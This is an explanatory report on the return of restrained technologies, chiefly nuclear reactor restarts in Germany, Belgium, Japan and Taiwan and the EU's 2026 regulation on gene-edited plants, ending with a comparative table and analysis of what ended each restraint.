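In a committee of Germany's federal parliament, the Greens dismissed Radiant's work on reactor restarts as pseudoscientific, saying it relied on newspaper articles and anonymous statements. Carsten Schneider, the Social Democratic environment minister, objects to nuclear power more generally. He calls it a high-risk technology that still needs subsidies after three-quarters of a century, and says wind and solar power are cheaper and leave no radioactive waste.

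Merz's immediate problem is that he lacks a majority for nuclear power. His conservatives favour it, but their coalition partners, the Social Democrats, do not. According to *Merz*, a report by the Estonian public broadcaster ERR, he could get a majority only with the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD), and he has ruled out working with that party. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht* (2026) covers the AfD's proposal for an expert commission on restarts. The AfD's support probably makes the idea harder for other parties to take up.

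Rainer Klute, who chairs Nuklearia, told German television that dismantling had done a lot of damage but that engineers could still reverse it for much less than new reactors would cost. He may be right about some plants, although the evidence comes mostly from people who already favour a return. For now, the phase-out is harder to reverse politically than technically, but restarting the old plants becomes harder with every component that workers remove.

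Germany's exit from nuclear power was never irreversible, because a future parliament could allow new reactors. Peters and Klute (2026), in *Der Atomausstieg als strategischer Fehler*, report that the economics minister, Katherina Reiche, wants to return to nuclear technology through small modular reactors but rejects reviving the old reactors. RWE, Germany's largest power company, may not help her. Its head, Markus Krebber, says that no supplier in the world will guarantee a completion date at a fixed price, so a private company cannot finance a small reactor.

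### What the German closures cost

The best-known estimate of the cost comes from *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha, 2022), which covers the years after 2011, when Germany had closed some of its reactors. The economists trained a machine-learning model on hourly power plant records to estimate how much electricity each plant would have produced if the closed reactors had kept running. They then put a price on the difference in fuel and operating costs, carbon emissions and air pollution.

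"The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out" found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power, at a cost to society of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Most of this cost came from deaths caused by air pollution. The 2019 working paper version had estimated a cost of about $12 billion and roughly 1,100 additional deaths a year. The gap between the versions shows how much the total depends on assumptions about pollution and the value of a life.

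The main objection is that the economists assume wind and solar power would have grown just as fast without the phase-out. Supporters of the phase-out see the closures and the expansion of renewables as parts of one policy. They argue that if the reactors had stayed open, there would have been less room on the grid for wind and solar and less political will to pay for them. Accounting for this could considerably reduce the estimate for later years. It would change the figures for 2011 and 2012 less, because eight reactors stopped almost at once and nobody can build replacement wind farms that quickly.

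The benefits of closure are harder to measure. The phase-out removed a small risk of a very costly accident and limited the amount of new radioactive waste. The economists conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the danger of an accident to judge that these benefits exceed the costs. Someone who gives special weight to rare disasters could disagree, but would still have to count the deaths coal smoke causes every year.

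### Belgium

Belgium's law of January 2003 banned new reactors and required the country's seven existing ones to close when they reached 40 years old. When the oldest reached that age in 2015, the government let them run for another ten years. The first closure came in September 2022, almost twenty years after the law was passed and seven months after Russia invaded Ukraine.

By then the government had changed its mind about the two newest reactors, Doel 4 and Tihange 3. In March 2022 it decided to negotiate a ten-year extension with their French owner, Engie. An energy minister from Groen, the Flemish green party, led the talks, although the greens had helped pass the 2003 law. Under the final agreement, the Belgian state took a half share in the two reactors and assumed Engie's responsibility for nuclear waste in return for €15 billion.

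Belgium's parliament repealed the phase-out law in May 2025. Two more reactors closed afterwards, Tihange 1 in September and Doel 2 before the end of the year. The repeal removed the old deadlines, but reactors also needed safety studies and maintenance to keep running. Engie's Belgian subsidiary had submitted studies for Doel 4 and Tihange 3 in 2024, then shut each reactor for about three months of inspection and maintenance.

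The Belgian government now wants to run Doel 4 and Tihange 3 until 2045 and to buy all seven reactors, including the closed ones. It began talks with Engie in April 2026. The two sides have missed deadlines of October 1 and November 4 and set another for December 12, according to World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026). They disagree mainly about the price. The Brussels Times' *Bart De Wever threatens to force nationalisation of Belgium's nuclear power plants* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Bart De Wever has prepared draft laws to force their nationalisation if the talks fail.

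Restarting the closed reactors could cost another €3 billion to €4 billion, partly to meet safety standards introduced after Fukushima. *Questions grow in Belgium over plan to nationalize Engie nuclear plants* (Erkul Dayanc, 2026) attributes this figure to the French newspaper Le Monde.

Even the parties behind the original law are reconsidering their opposition to nuclear power. Groen and its French-speaking counterpart, Ecolo, voted against the repeal in 2025. In November 2026 Groen's leadership proposed that the party recognise a role for nuclear power if it is safe, affordable and quick to build. It cited the geopolitical situation, growing demand for electricity and poor preparation for the phase-out, according to ABC Color's *Partidos ecologistas belgas se plantean revisar su histórico rechazo a la energía* (2026). Groen still considers large new plants too expensive. Ecolo's co-president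 said her party's answer was no "for now".

### Japan

Japan had 54 reactors before the Fukushima accident. Most shut down for required regular inspections rather than on government orders, and after the accident operators could not get agreement to restart them. The last one stopped in May 2012, leaving the country without nuclear power for the first time in 42 years. Two reactors restarted that July but stopped again in 2013.

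A new regulator issued stricter standards in July 2013, covering earthquakes, tsunamis and terrorist attacks. To restart a reactor, an operator now has to pass a safety review and, by custom, win the local governor's approval. The first reactors to do so restarted in August and October 2015. By 2026, 15 of the 33 usable reactors were operating again, and another 21 were permanently closed.

In 2014 Japan's government promised to rely on nuclear power as little as possible. It dropped that promise in February 2025 and now aims to get 20 percent of the country's electricity from nuclear power by the 2040 fiscal year, up from less than 10 percent. The Japan News' *Restarted Reactor Key Milestone in Japan Energy Policy Aiming to Harness Nuclear* (2026) attributes the change partly to the electricity that the AI and semiconductor industries will need. Household bills are also a factor, as customers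 of Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO) pay at least 10 percent more than those of two utilities in western Japan that have restarted more reactors.

TEPCO, which also owned the Fukushima plant, restarted Unit 6 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in January 2026, its first reactor restart since the accident. The unit had been idle for almost 14 years. Control-rod alarms and an electrical fault interrupted the start-up, and commercial operation began on April 16, seven weeks later than planned. TEPCO has spent nearly 1.2 trillion yen ($7.4 billion) on safety improvements at the site, according to CNA's *Japan restarts operations at world’s largest nuclear plant*.

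The new safety reviews can also stop a restart. Chubu Electric Power admitted in January 2026 that it might have understated the earthquake risk at its Hamaoka plant, and the regulator later found that the company had tried to hide evidence. In September the company's president and chairman resigned, and it withdrew its application to restart two reactors, according to Nippon.com's *Japan’s Nuclear Power Plants in 2026*.

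Japan returned to ordinary use of nuclear power because its shutdown left most of the plants in place. The government never committed to demolishing them, so owners had a reason to keep maintaining and improving the reactors even while they earned nothing.

### Taiwan

Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party came to power in 2016 and promised a "nuclear-free homeland" by 2025. It let the reactors' 40-year licences expire, and the last reactor, at Maanshan, shut down in May 2025. Natural gas and coal replaced much of the lost nuclear output and produced 83 percent of the island's electricity in 2025.

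The policy faced reversal almost as soon as it was complete. In a referendum that August, 74.2 percent voted to restart Maanshan, but the proposal failed because the 4.3 million votes in favour fell short of the required five million, a quarter of the electorate. By November the party that had closed the plants was preparing to reopen two of them.

Taiwan's leaders worry about air pollution, the AI industry's demand for electricity, and war. If China blockaded the island, Taiwan's natural gas would run out in 10 days and its coal in seven weeks, according to an American war game that a legislator cites in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan could re-start No. 3 nuclear plant in 2028* (2026). Nuclear fuel takes up little space and lasts much longer.

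The regulator approved the restart plan for Maanshan in September 2026. Taipower, the state power company, must still carry out inspections and submit the results before it can get permission to run the plant, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Kehrtwende bei der Atomkraft*. The economics minister expects electricity in 2028 at the earliest.

### What a parliament cannot vote back

A parliament that repeals a nuclear phase-out cannot restore plants that have already been dismantled, and the Belgian government seems to have understood this. When it opened talks with Engie in April 2026, all dismantling stopped immediately, and the state agreed to compensate the company for costs it had already incurred. Workers had been due to remove important control equipment from Tihange 1 within weeks, according to Belgian press reports cited in The Brussels Times' *Belgium set to nationalise Engie's nuclear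 reactors*. Officials reportedly regard that reactor as one of the best candidates for a restart.

Bavaria's environment ministry approved the dismantling of the Isar 2 nuclear plant in March 2024, and PreussenElektra expects to finish by the end of the 2030s, according to World Nuclear News' *Permit issued for dismantling of Isar 2*. The minister, Thorsten Glauber, issued the permit even though he opposed the dismantling. In a statement from the state government (Bayerische Staatsregierung) at the time, he compared closing the plant to forcing a perfectly healthy 50-year-old to retire.

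An old nuclear plant can become impossible to restart even if it isn't demolished. Taipower is trying to revive the Maanshan and Kuosheng plants, but it has given up on Jinshan, the oldest of the three, because its equipment had deteriorated too far. Jinshan's reactors closed in 2018 and 2019.

Skills disappear as well. Half the staff at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa's Unit 6 had never worked at an operating plant, so TEPCO sent them to other plants to learn how a running reactor sounds, smells and vibrates. Germany has no working power reactor where it could train new staff. The former managers say that reactors of German design or similar types still run in Spain, Switzerland and the Netherlands. Training there would help, but a restart would then depend on foreign operators.

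Demolishing reactors and losing skilled workers prolong a phase-out more than a law can, but they do not make it permanent. Italy has no reactor left to restart and few people who ever ran one, yet its parliament voted to return to nuclear power. If the minister's forecast is right, the first nuclear electricity will come at least eight years after that vote.

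## Gene-edited plants in the European Union

The European Union required approval for each genetically modified crop rather than banning them outright, but governments approved almost none for planting. In June 2026 the EU decided to exempt many gene-edited plants from this system, starting in July 2028. Older kinds of genetically modified crops stay under the old rules.

### A foreign gene and an edited gene

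Maize shows the difference between the two techniques. Spanish farmers grow MON810, a variety into which the American company Monsanto inserted a gene from a soil bacterium. The gene makes the plant produce a protein that kills the corn borer, a caterpillar that tunnels through maize stalks. Breeders could not have added this gene by crossing, because neither maize nor its relatives have it. Biologists call MON810 transgenic, meaning that it carries a gene from an unrelated species.

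Waxy maize, whose starch makes a good thickener, has a broken copy of a gene that ordinary maize uses to make one of the two components of starch. It needs no foreign gene. The mutation first arose naturally, and breeders spent years crossing it into their best varieties. Scientists at the seed company Corteva instead deleted most of the gene in modern varieties.

They used CRISPR, a method first described in 2012. A guide molecule leads an enzyme to a chosen stretch of DNA, which the enzyme cuts. The cell repairs the cut, often losing or adding a few letters of the genetic code, which can disable the gene. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2024) notes that Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR, compared it to a "surgical scalpel". The comparison slightly overstates its precision, since the enzyme sometimes cuts in the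 wrong place.

The new EU law covers two techniques, targeted mutagenesis and cisgenesis. The European Commission's *New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)* defines targeted mutagenesis as changing a plant's DNA at a chosen place without inserting material from another species, and cisgenesis as adding genetic material from a plant that could breed with the recipient.

### How approvals stopped

The EU approved several modified crops in the 1990s, including MON810 in 1998. Public opposition then grew quickly, partly because mad cow disease had damaged trust in food regulators. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. Approvals had already stopped the previous autumn and did not resume until May 2004, when the Commission allowed imports of a modified sweetcorn. The United States,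 Canada and Argentina challenged the standstill at the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that it had caused undue delay.

During the standstill, the EU wrote the rules that the five governments wanted. Directive 2001/18 requires a company to assess the environmental risks of a modified organism before releasing it and to monitor it afterwards. Two regulations from 2003 added an approval procedure for modified food and animal feed, and required labels and records that trace products from the seed to the shop.

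The new rules formally ended the standstill, but few planting approvals followed. In 2001 the seed company Pioneer applied for planting approval for an insect-resistant maize. In 2013 an EU court found that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act on the application. When ministers considered the application in February 2014, 19 of the 28 governments opposed it, too few to reject it under the voting rules. The Commission could then have approved the maize but did not. The chemical company BASF won approval in 2010 for a potato with altered starch, but stopped selling it in Europe after two seasons and moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina.

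In 2015 the EU allowed governments to ban the planting of a modified crop even if it had passed the safety assessment, for reasons such as land use or the effect on other farmers. Seventeen countries and four regions opted out that year. The Commission had hoped that governments would stop blocking EU-wide approvals once they could ban planting in their own territory, but no new crop reached the fields.

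MON810 is still the only genetically modified crop that European farmers grow commercially, almost entirely in Spain and Portugal. The EU also imports tens of millions of tonnes of soya a year, much of it genetically modified, to feed its pigs, poultry and cattle. Genetically modified feed must be labelled, but meat, milk and eggs from animals that eat it do not need a label. Italy likewise refused to produce nuclear electricity but continued to import it.

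Besides the procedure, modified crops faced consumer resistance. *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation*, from GMWatch, a group that campaigns against modified crops, attributes their near absence from Europe to "opposition from consumers and the market". If that is right, many farmers would have had trouble selling a modified harvest even with permission to grow it. Still, governments and the Commission repeatedly held up crops that companies were trying to sell, and Spanish farmers have kept planting the one modified crop available to them. The near absence is therefore a case of restraint, although consumer resistance makes it hard to tell how much more Europe would have grown without the rules.

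### The ruling of July 2018

Since the middle of the twentieth century, breeders have treated seeds with radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations, then kept the few useful plants. Directive 2001/18 exempts plants made by mutagenesis from its requirements. When CRISPR arrived, companies hoped the exemption would cover their edited plants, since editing also causes mutations.

The French farmers' union Confédération paysanne and several other groups objected, and a French court referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice. On July 25, 2018, in Case C-528/16, the Court ruled that the exemption did not cover methods that had appeared or mostly developed since the directive was adopted in 2001. The directive's preamble reserved the exemption for methods with a long safety record, which gene editing did not have. The judges were deciding what legislators had meant in 2001 and made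 no finding that edited plants were dangerous.

After the ruling, a plant with one known change needed the same approval as a transgenic crop, even though a plant with thousands of unknown changes from radiation needed none. The ruling was hard to enforce because no laboratory test can distinguish an edited plant from a conventional one if their DNA is identical. In those cases, an inspector has to rely on the breeder's records.

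### From a study to a law

In November 2019 the national governments asked the Commission to study the consequences of the ruling. The Commission published its study in April 2021 and concluded that the existing law was unsuited to plants made by targeted mutagenesis and cisgenesis. It proposed a new law on July 5, 2023.

Debate over the next two and a half years was largely about labels and patents. In February 2024 the European Parliament called for labels on all products from edited plants, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *European Union takes giant leap forward toward embracing technologically enhanced agriculture* (2025). Parliament also wanted to ban patents on such plants. The governments accepted neither demand in full. Negotiators reached a deal on December 3, 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2025).

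The Council, where national governments vote, adopted the deal on April 21, 2026. Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts text governing use of new genomic techniques* lists Austria, Croatia, Hungary, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia as voting against, with Belgium, Bulgaria and Germany abstaining. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The 18 countries in favour have about 66 percent of the EU's population, just above the 65 percent the law needed. Parliament approved the text without amendments on June 17.

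The law is Regulation (EU) 2026/1388, published in the Official Journal on June 26, 2026 (OJ L, 2026/1388). According to the European Commission, it entered into force on July 16, 2026, and its rules apply from July 17, 2028. Until then, the old rules still apply to every edited plant.

### The test for NGT-1

The EU calls gene editing and related methods "new genomic techniques", or NGTs. The European Parliament and Council's law, *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), divides the plants it covers into two classes. NGT-1 plants are those that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, and the law treats them almost like ordinary plants. All other plants made by targeted mutagenesis or cisgenesis are NGT-2, and the rules for genetically modified organisms still apply to them.

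A plant qualifies as NGT-1 if its genetic changes stay within these limits:

- Targeted mutagenesis may replace or insert up to 20 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, at each place. It may delete any number.
- Targeted mutagenesis may make no more than three changes in any one protein-coding sequence, the part of a gene that spells out a protein. This limit does not apply to the DNA that regulates the gene.
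- Cisgenesis may insert a sequence of any length if it is a continuous stretch from the plant's gene pool, meaning the DNA of its own species and of others with which breeders can cross it. The insertion must not interrupt an existing gene, unless the resulting combination already occurs in that gene pool. Similar conditions apply when breeders replace, flip or move longer stretches.
- The total number of changes may not exceed 20 per monoploid genome, which is one basic set of chromosomes.

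The last limit depends on how many sets of chromosomes the species has. Maize, with two sets, may have up to 40 changes, and bread wheat, with six, may have up to 120. The law does not specify whether the same change on both copies of a chromosome counts once or twice, and the Commission still has to write detailed rules on the evidence breeders must submit.

Two traits disqualify a plant, however small the genetic change. One is herbicide tolerance, because farmers grow such crops so they can spray them, and careless spraying can breed resistant weeds. The other is producing a known insecticidal substance, which might harm pollinators as well as pests. Both exclusions depend on the traits the breeder intends to create.

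Suppose a breeder wants a bread wheat that resists powdery mildew, a fungal disease. The fungus needs a certain wheat gene to infect the plant. Wheat has three versions of this gene and two copies of each, so the breeder uses CRISPR to disable all six. She inserts a bacterial gene for CRISPR's cutting enzyme, and must remove that gene by crossing before applying. The table shows how the law would classify her wheat and some variations on it.

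| The imagined wheat | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Small deletions disable all six copies of the gene | NGT-1 | Deletions can be any length, and six changes are far below the limit of 120 |
| She also inserts a 3,000-letter resistance gene from a wild grass that crosses with wheat | NGT-1 | The gene comes from the gene pool and interrupts no existing gene |
| She inserts 25 letters that no related plant has | NGT-2 | The limit for such an insertion is 20 letters |
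| She makes four changes in one protein-coding sequence | NGT-2 | The limit is three |
| She makes four changes in the DNA that regulates the gene | NGT-1 | The limit of three does not apply there |
| She changes one letter to make the wheat survive a weedkiller | NGT-2 | Herbicide tolerance is an excluded trait |
| She leaves a bacterial gene in the wheat | Neither | The plant is transgenic and stays under the old law |

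### From verification to the shop

Before a breeder can plant NGT-1 crops outdoors or sell them, an authority must verify their NGT-1 status. For a field trial, the breeder applies to a national authority, which has 30 working days to write a report. The Commission and other governments then have 20 days to object, and if they do, the Commission decides. Breeders who skip European field trials apply to the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on food risks. EFSA and the Commission have 30 working days each, so the procedure should take about three months.

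To verify a plant, officials check its DNA changes and intended traits against the list, without a risk assessment. A plant that passes is exempt from the rules on modified organisms, but ordinary food and seed law still applies. Food with a significantly changed composition may need a separate safety assessment as a novel food. Descendants bred by ordinary crossing need no new verification.

| | NGT-1 | NGT-2 |
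|---|---|---|
| Before release | Verification of status | Risk assessment and authorisation |
| Label on seed | "NGT-1" and an identification number | Genetically modified |
| Label on food | None | Genetically modified |
| National planting bans | Not under the rules for modified organisms | Allowed |
| Organic farming | Banned | Banned |

Bags of NGT-1 wheat seed will be labelled as such, but bread made from the wheat will not. A public database and the official catalogues of plant varieties will also list NGT-1 plants, so that farmers and food companies can avoid them.

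The law eases some requirements for NGT-2 plants. Regulators can tailor the data they request to each plant, and applicants can argue that it needs no environmental monitoring. EFSA normally has six months to give its opinion on food and feed, or four if the plant has a listed useful trait such as disease resistance or higher yield. The first renewal of an authorisation normally makes it permanent. But an NGT-2 crop still faces national planting bans and a label that many European shoppers dislike, so breeders will have a strong reason to stay within the NGT-1 limits.

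### What the limits measure

The French food safety agency, ANSES, criticized the Commission's draft limits in a December 2023 opinion. It argued that the limits lacked a scientific justification and that a plant's risk depends on what its genetic changes do, not on their number or length. In a later report, it recommended assessing edited plants case by case, because a small edit could change a plant's nutritional value or make it more toxic.

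Parliament asked EFSA to respond. In July 2024 EFSA replied that the types and numbers of genetic changes the draft allowed also occur through natural mutation and conventional breeding. It considered NGT-1 plants equivalent to conventional ones in their genetic changes and potential risks, and identified no additional hazards from the editing techniques.

A rough calculation supports part of EFSA's case. One of wheat's six sets of chromosomes contains about 5 billion letters. In thale cress, a small weed that geneticists study, around 7 letters per billion mutate in each generation. If wheat mutates at a similar rate, each set gains

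5 billion × 7 per billion ≈ 35

new changes in every generation without any help from a breeder. This is more than the law's limit of 20.

However, random mutations are scattered across the genome, and most have no noticeable effect. A breeder using gene editing chooses where to make changes and can disable all six copies of a wheat gene at once, which would take a very long time to happen by chance. A 20-letter insertion has about a trillion (4^20) possible sequences, so the one the breeder chose would practically never arise naturally at the chosen place. The kinds of change that the law allows "could also occur naturally", but that is not true in any practical sense of every particular plant.

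ANSES is right that the limits do not measure danger, because a single changed DNA letter can make a plant harmful and a long insertion can be harmless. But conventional breeding can also produce harmful plants, and it needs no such assessment. In the 1960s, American breeders used ordinary crossing to produce a potato called Lenape, which they released and then withdrew a few years later because it contained too much of a natural poison.

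The disagreement is therefore about whether conventional breeding is an acceptable standard of safety. EFSA's argument works for anyone who accepts that standard. Someone who thinks editing will let breeders make more drastic changes much faster has a reason to want checks that conventional breeding never needed. The strongest version of that position would also include checks on risky new traits in conventional plants, which are not systematically assessed under either the old law or the new one.

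The legislators changed the limits after this exchange. The 2023 draft allowed 20 changes per plant, regardless of how many chromosome sets it had. The final law allows six times as many in bread wheat, but adds the limit of three per protein-coding sequence. EFSA's opinion on the draft does not directly cover the higher total, but its reasoning probably applies to it too, because breeding with radiation or chemicals causes many more mutations than that.

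### Breeders, organic growers and small seed firms

Plant breeders and the main farm lobbies wanted the reform. The seed industry association Euroseeds (2026) welcomed the Council's vote and urged Parliament to follow. In Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament*, Copa and Cogeca, which represent farmers and agricultural co-operatives, call the decision a "landmark". Supporters expect crops that cope better with drought and need less pesticide. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* lists drought-tolerant maize, disease-resistant potatoes and low-gluten wheat as examples on sale or in advanced development outside the EU. Companies elsewhere also sell edited plants with less pressing benefits, such as mushrooms and bananas that do not turn brown, according to EUbusiness.

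Organic growers may not use NGT-1 plants, and they worry about the cost of keeping them out. BIO AUSTRIA (2026), an association of Austrian organic farmers, argues that the law takes away shoppers' ability to choose and violates the precautionary principle, which lets regulators restrict something before anyone has proved it harmful. ARGE Gentechnik-frei, the Austrian association for food made without genetic engineering, wants working systems to identify and trace the plants before the rules take effect (*Slowakei klagt gegen EU-NGT-Verordnung*, 2026).

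The law partly addresses organic growers' concerns. If traces of an NGT-1 plant get into an organic crop by accident or for technically unavoidable reasons, the crop can still be sold as organic. But the law does not oblige buyers who promise customers food free of gene editing to accept the harvest, and those buyers may be unable to test for gene editing. Seed labels help farmers choose what to plant, but the harvested grain does not carry them, so the organic sector will have to pay for its own records to trace it.

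Even people who accept the safety argument disagree about patents. Reddie & Grose's *The NGT Plant Protection Landscape* (2026) explains that European patent law excludes plants that breeders produce only by crossing and selection, but allows patents on plants made by targeted mutation. Because safety law and patent law apply different tests, an edited wheat can count as equivalent to a conventional one under the first and as an invention under the second. This worries small seed firms.

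Small firms depend on breeding from one another's varieties. If a variety has no patented traits, a rival can cross it with its own plants and sell the offspring. If it has a patented trait, many countries still allow the crossing, but the rival needs a licence to sell any offspring that keeps the trait. A variety with several patented traits could require several licences. A large company can pay lawyers to handle this, but a family firm may avoid such varieties. IFOAM Organics Europe's *Council reached worrisome position on NGT Proposal* links to an infographic that calls edited plants combined with patents a "ticking time bomb".

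The final law requires anyone who applies for NGT-1 status to list the relevant patents they know of. A patent holder who applies must also declare whether it is willing to license on fair terms, and may answer no. Mondaq's *Agritech Thymes* points out that nobody checks whether the information is accurate, although leaving it out makes the application inadmissible. The Commission must oversee a voluntary code of conduct by January 2028 and study the effect of patents one year after the first products reach the market. If the study finds serious problems, the Commission must propose legislation where appropriate. By then, the largest companies may already hold patents on many of the most useful traits.

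Slovakia is suing Parliament and the Council over the law, and a group led by the German organic breeder Dottenfelder Bio-Saat has brought a separate case, according to GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*. Deutschlandfunk's *Gentechnikverordnung der EU* (2026) reports that the group argues that dropping testing and labelling requirements for some modified plants was unlawful and that the position on patents is unclear. Before the Council vote, Austria had raised a related objection that exempting NGT-1 plants from risk assessment conflicts with the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on trade in modified organisms. The lawsuits do not stop the law from taking effect, but the judges could annul all or part of it.

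### England's earlier reform

England relaxed its rules first, after Britain left the EU. The Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act of 2023 exempts plants from the rules for genetically modified organisms if their changes could have arisen naturally or through traditional breeding. The detailed regulations took effect in November 2025. The Act has no numerical limits like those in the EU law and does not exclude herbicide tolerance. Under a new agreement on food and plant trade, however, the EU's rules are due to apply in Great Britain from July 17, 2028, according to HGF Law's *Precision-Bred Plants* (2026). Plants already approved in England can stay on the market there during a transition, but the English system is due to end on October 17, 2029, and any plant without the required EU status must then be withdrawn.

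### How far the plants have come back

As of December 2026, gene-edited plants in the EU are still in the first stage of return, permission. Legislators have changed the law, but breeders cannot use the new procedure until July 2028. Before then, the Commission must specify what evidence breeders must provide, and EFSA must publish guidance for applicants.

Seed for some edited crops exists outside the EU, but a variety bred for Iowa may do badly in Poland. European breeders must produce locally suitable varieties and put those of the main farm crops through the usual registration trials, which generally take at least two years. If a breeder had everything else ready and applied on the first day of the new rules, verification would take until about October 2028, and farmers could sow the seed the following spring. The first ordinary harvests are unlikely before 2029, and most crops will probably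 take longer. The restraint on edited plants that the Court confirmed in 2018 will have lasted ten years by the time the new rules apply.

Transgenic crops have not returned. According to the regulation's preamble, the rules for them do not need to change. GMWatch, which has fought genetically modified crops for decades, concedes in *Review 606* that the industry has been unable to roll back the existing restrictions. MON810 could not qualify under the new law even if its foreign gene were ignored, because it produces an insecticide. It is still the only genetically modified crop grown in European fields, more than 25 years after five governments moved to block new approvals.

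## What ended each restraint, and whether the technology caught up

The outcomes range from Japan, where 15 reactors are selling electricity again, to Europe, where farmers still have only one genetically modified crop to grow. The table includes the three closed American reactors for comparison, although their owners shut them for commercial reasons, not out of restraint.

| Case | Barrier | Years held | What ended it | What survived meanwhile | Stage in December 2026 |
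|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic flight over the United States | Federal ban | 53, still in force | Nothing yet; repeal proposed after a presidential order | Military jets, NASA research | Permission proposed |
| Three closed American reactors | No profitable customer | 4 to 7 | Subsidies and technology companies' contracts | Most of each plant | Hardware under repair, none generating |
| New American reactors | Cost, regulation, weak demand | About 30 without an order | Federal support, later data-centre demand | A fleet of about 100 running reactors | Two large ones in use, smaller designs under construction |
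| Italy | Referendums | 39 | A vote in parliament | Imports of nuclear electricity, but no plants | Framework law only |
| Germany | Phase-out laws | 15 since 2011 | Nothing yet | Partly dismantled plants | No return |
| Belgium | Phase-out law | 22 | Repeal after an energy crisis | Two running reactors | Two in ordinary use |
| Japan | Shutdown after Fukushima | 4, and far longer at most plants | New safety standards and reviews | Most of the plants | 15 in ordinary use |
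| Taiwan | Government policy | 9 | Worries about energy supply | Two of three plants | Restart plan approved for one plant |
| Gene-edited plants in the EU | Court ruling | 8, and 10 by July 2028 | A new regulation | Laboratory work, crops abroad | Permission from July 2028 |
| Transgenic crops in the EU | Approval system and political opposition | 28 | Nothing yet | One crop in Spain and Portugal | No new crop |

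How quickly a technology returns depends less on how long it was restrained than on what survived the restraint. Japan and Belgium kept reactors that could run, and some are in ordinary use, whereas Italy has changed its law but has no reactors to restart. Most of these cases are in the table because the technology returned in some form, so they cannot show how often restraint ends.

### Buyers and technical fixes

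A new buyer best explains the return of Three Mile Island and Duane Arnold, which depend on the contracts with Microsoft and Google. This explanation fits Palisades less well because the government partly created the demand for its power. According to WMUK's *Holtec begins refueling Palisades' nuclear reactor* (2026), two rural co-operatives, Wolverine Power and Hoosier Energy, will buy all of the plant's output. A federal subsidy is helping them buy it.

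Demand from data centres and chip factories also influenced Japan and Taiwan. New demand doesn't explain what happened with European crops, because seed companies wanted to sell modified plants from the beginning and no new group of customers appeared. Nor does it explain the supersonic proposal, because although data centres may help to pay for Boom's engine, the buyers of its turbines have no stake in how fast airliners fly over land.

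The supersonic and gene-editing cases depend more on a technical change that removed the original objection. According to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026), the FAA calls its ban "outdated" and "unnecessary" because pilots can fly faster than sound without a boom reaching the ground. But NASA had shown this before Boom Supersonic did, and the ban stayed. The FAA acknowledges that the president's order sped up its work. The technique gave officials a good reason to repeal the ban, but it took a political decision to make them act.

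CRISPR had a similar role in Europe. One of the main objections to modified crops had been that they contained genes from unrelated species, and CRISPR let breeders improve a plant without adding any. The EU still took 14 years after the method was first described to pass a law for it, and the technique did not satisfy people who object to patents or want labels on food.

Nuclear power has had no comparable fix. Reactors still produce long-lived waste, and a serious accident is still possible. Japan has come closest to a fix, since its new standards deal with the earthquake and tsunami risks that the Fukushima accident exposed.

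### Governments, rivals and memory

A change of ruling party explains less than one might expect about whether nuclear power returned. WVPE's *Historic Palisades nuclear plant restart may only be weeks away* (2026) reports that the Biden and then the Trump administrations pushed for the Palisades restart, as did Michigan's Democratic governor, Gretchen Whitmer. The Taiwanese party that closed the island's reactors is now preparing to reopen two of them. In Belgium, a green minister negotiated to extend the lives of two reactors that her own party had helped to mark for closure. In Italy, Silvio Berlusconi wanted new reactors, but voters blocked them.

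Supersonic flight is the clearest exception, because President Trump's order set off the repeal. But the FAA traces part of its work to a 2018 law in which Congress told it to lead in writing policies and standards for civil supersonic aircraft. The House passed its 2026 bill by voice vote, which suggests that few members of either party objected strongly.

One form of rivalry with other countries is the wish to lead. Trump's order is titled "Leading the World in Supersonic Flight", and Greenberg Traurig describes American policy as part of "a global race to field civil and military solutions". After working for several years towards a common international noise standard, the FAA now proposes an American limit on sonic booms instead of waiting until 2031 for the international one. Yet no other country has a supersonic airliner in service, so the United States has no rival to catch up with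 in civil aircraft.

The other cause is fear of losing energy supplies. Russia's invasion of Ukraine influenced Italy and Belgium, and the threat of a Chinese blockade influenced Taiwan. This is probably the most widespread cause among the countries that voted to leave nuclear power, though Germany completed its phase-out despite it.

Fading memory of the harm is the weakest explanation. It fits best in Italy, where support for new kinds of nuclear plant is strongest among people too young to remember Chernobyl. But young Italians may also worry more about the climate, and a single survey cannot separate the two explanations. Fear can also return quickly. After Fukushima in 2011, almost 25 years after the first referendum, an even larger majority of Italian voters rejected nuclear power.

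Japan began its lasting reactor restarts four years after Fukushima, when people still remembered the accident. The FAA writes that the concerns behind the 1973 supersonic ban "remain true today", and it proposes a limit that should keep any recognisable boom off the ground. Forgetting could have made the proposal easier to accept, since most Americans have never lived with daily sonic booms, but National Law Review reports that environmental and anti-noise groups are already signalling their opposition.

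### A narrower version comes back

Restrained technologies often return in a smaller or more limited form. Under the FAA's proposal, airliners could fly over land at about Mach 1.15, while Concorde cruised at Mach 2. The EU is relaxing its rules for edited plants without foreign genes, but not for those that tolerate weedkillers. Italy wants small reactors instead of the large ones it gave up. In each case the public keeps much of the protection it originally wanted. The FAA's proposal therefore doesn't fully support the claim that restraint fails, because loud booms over American cities would still be illegal.

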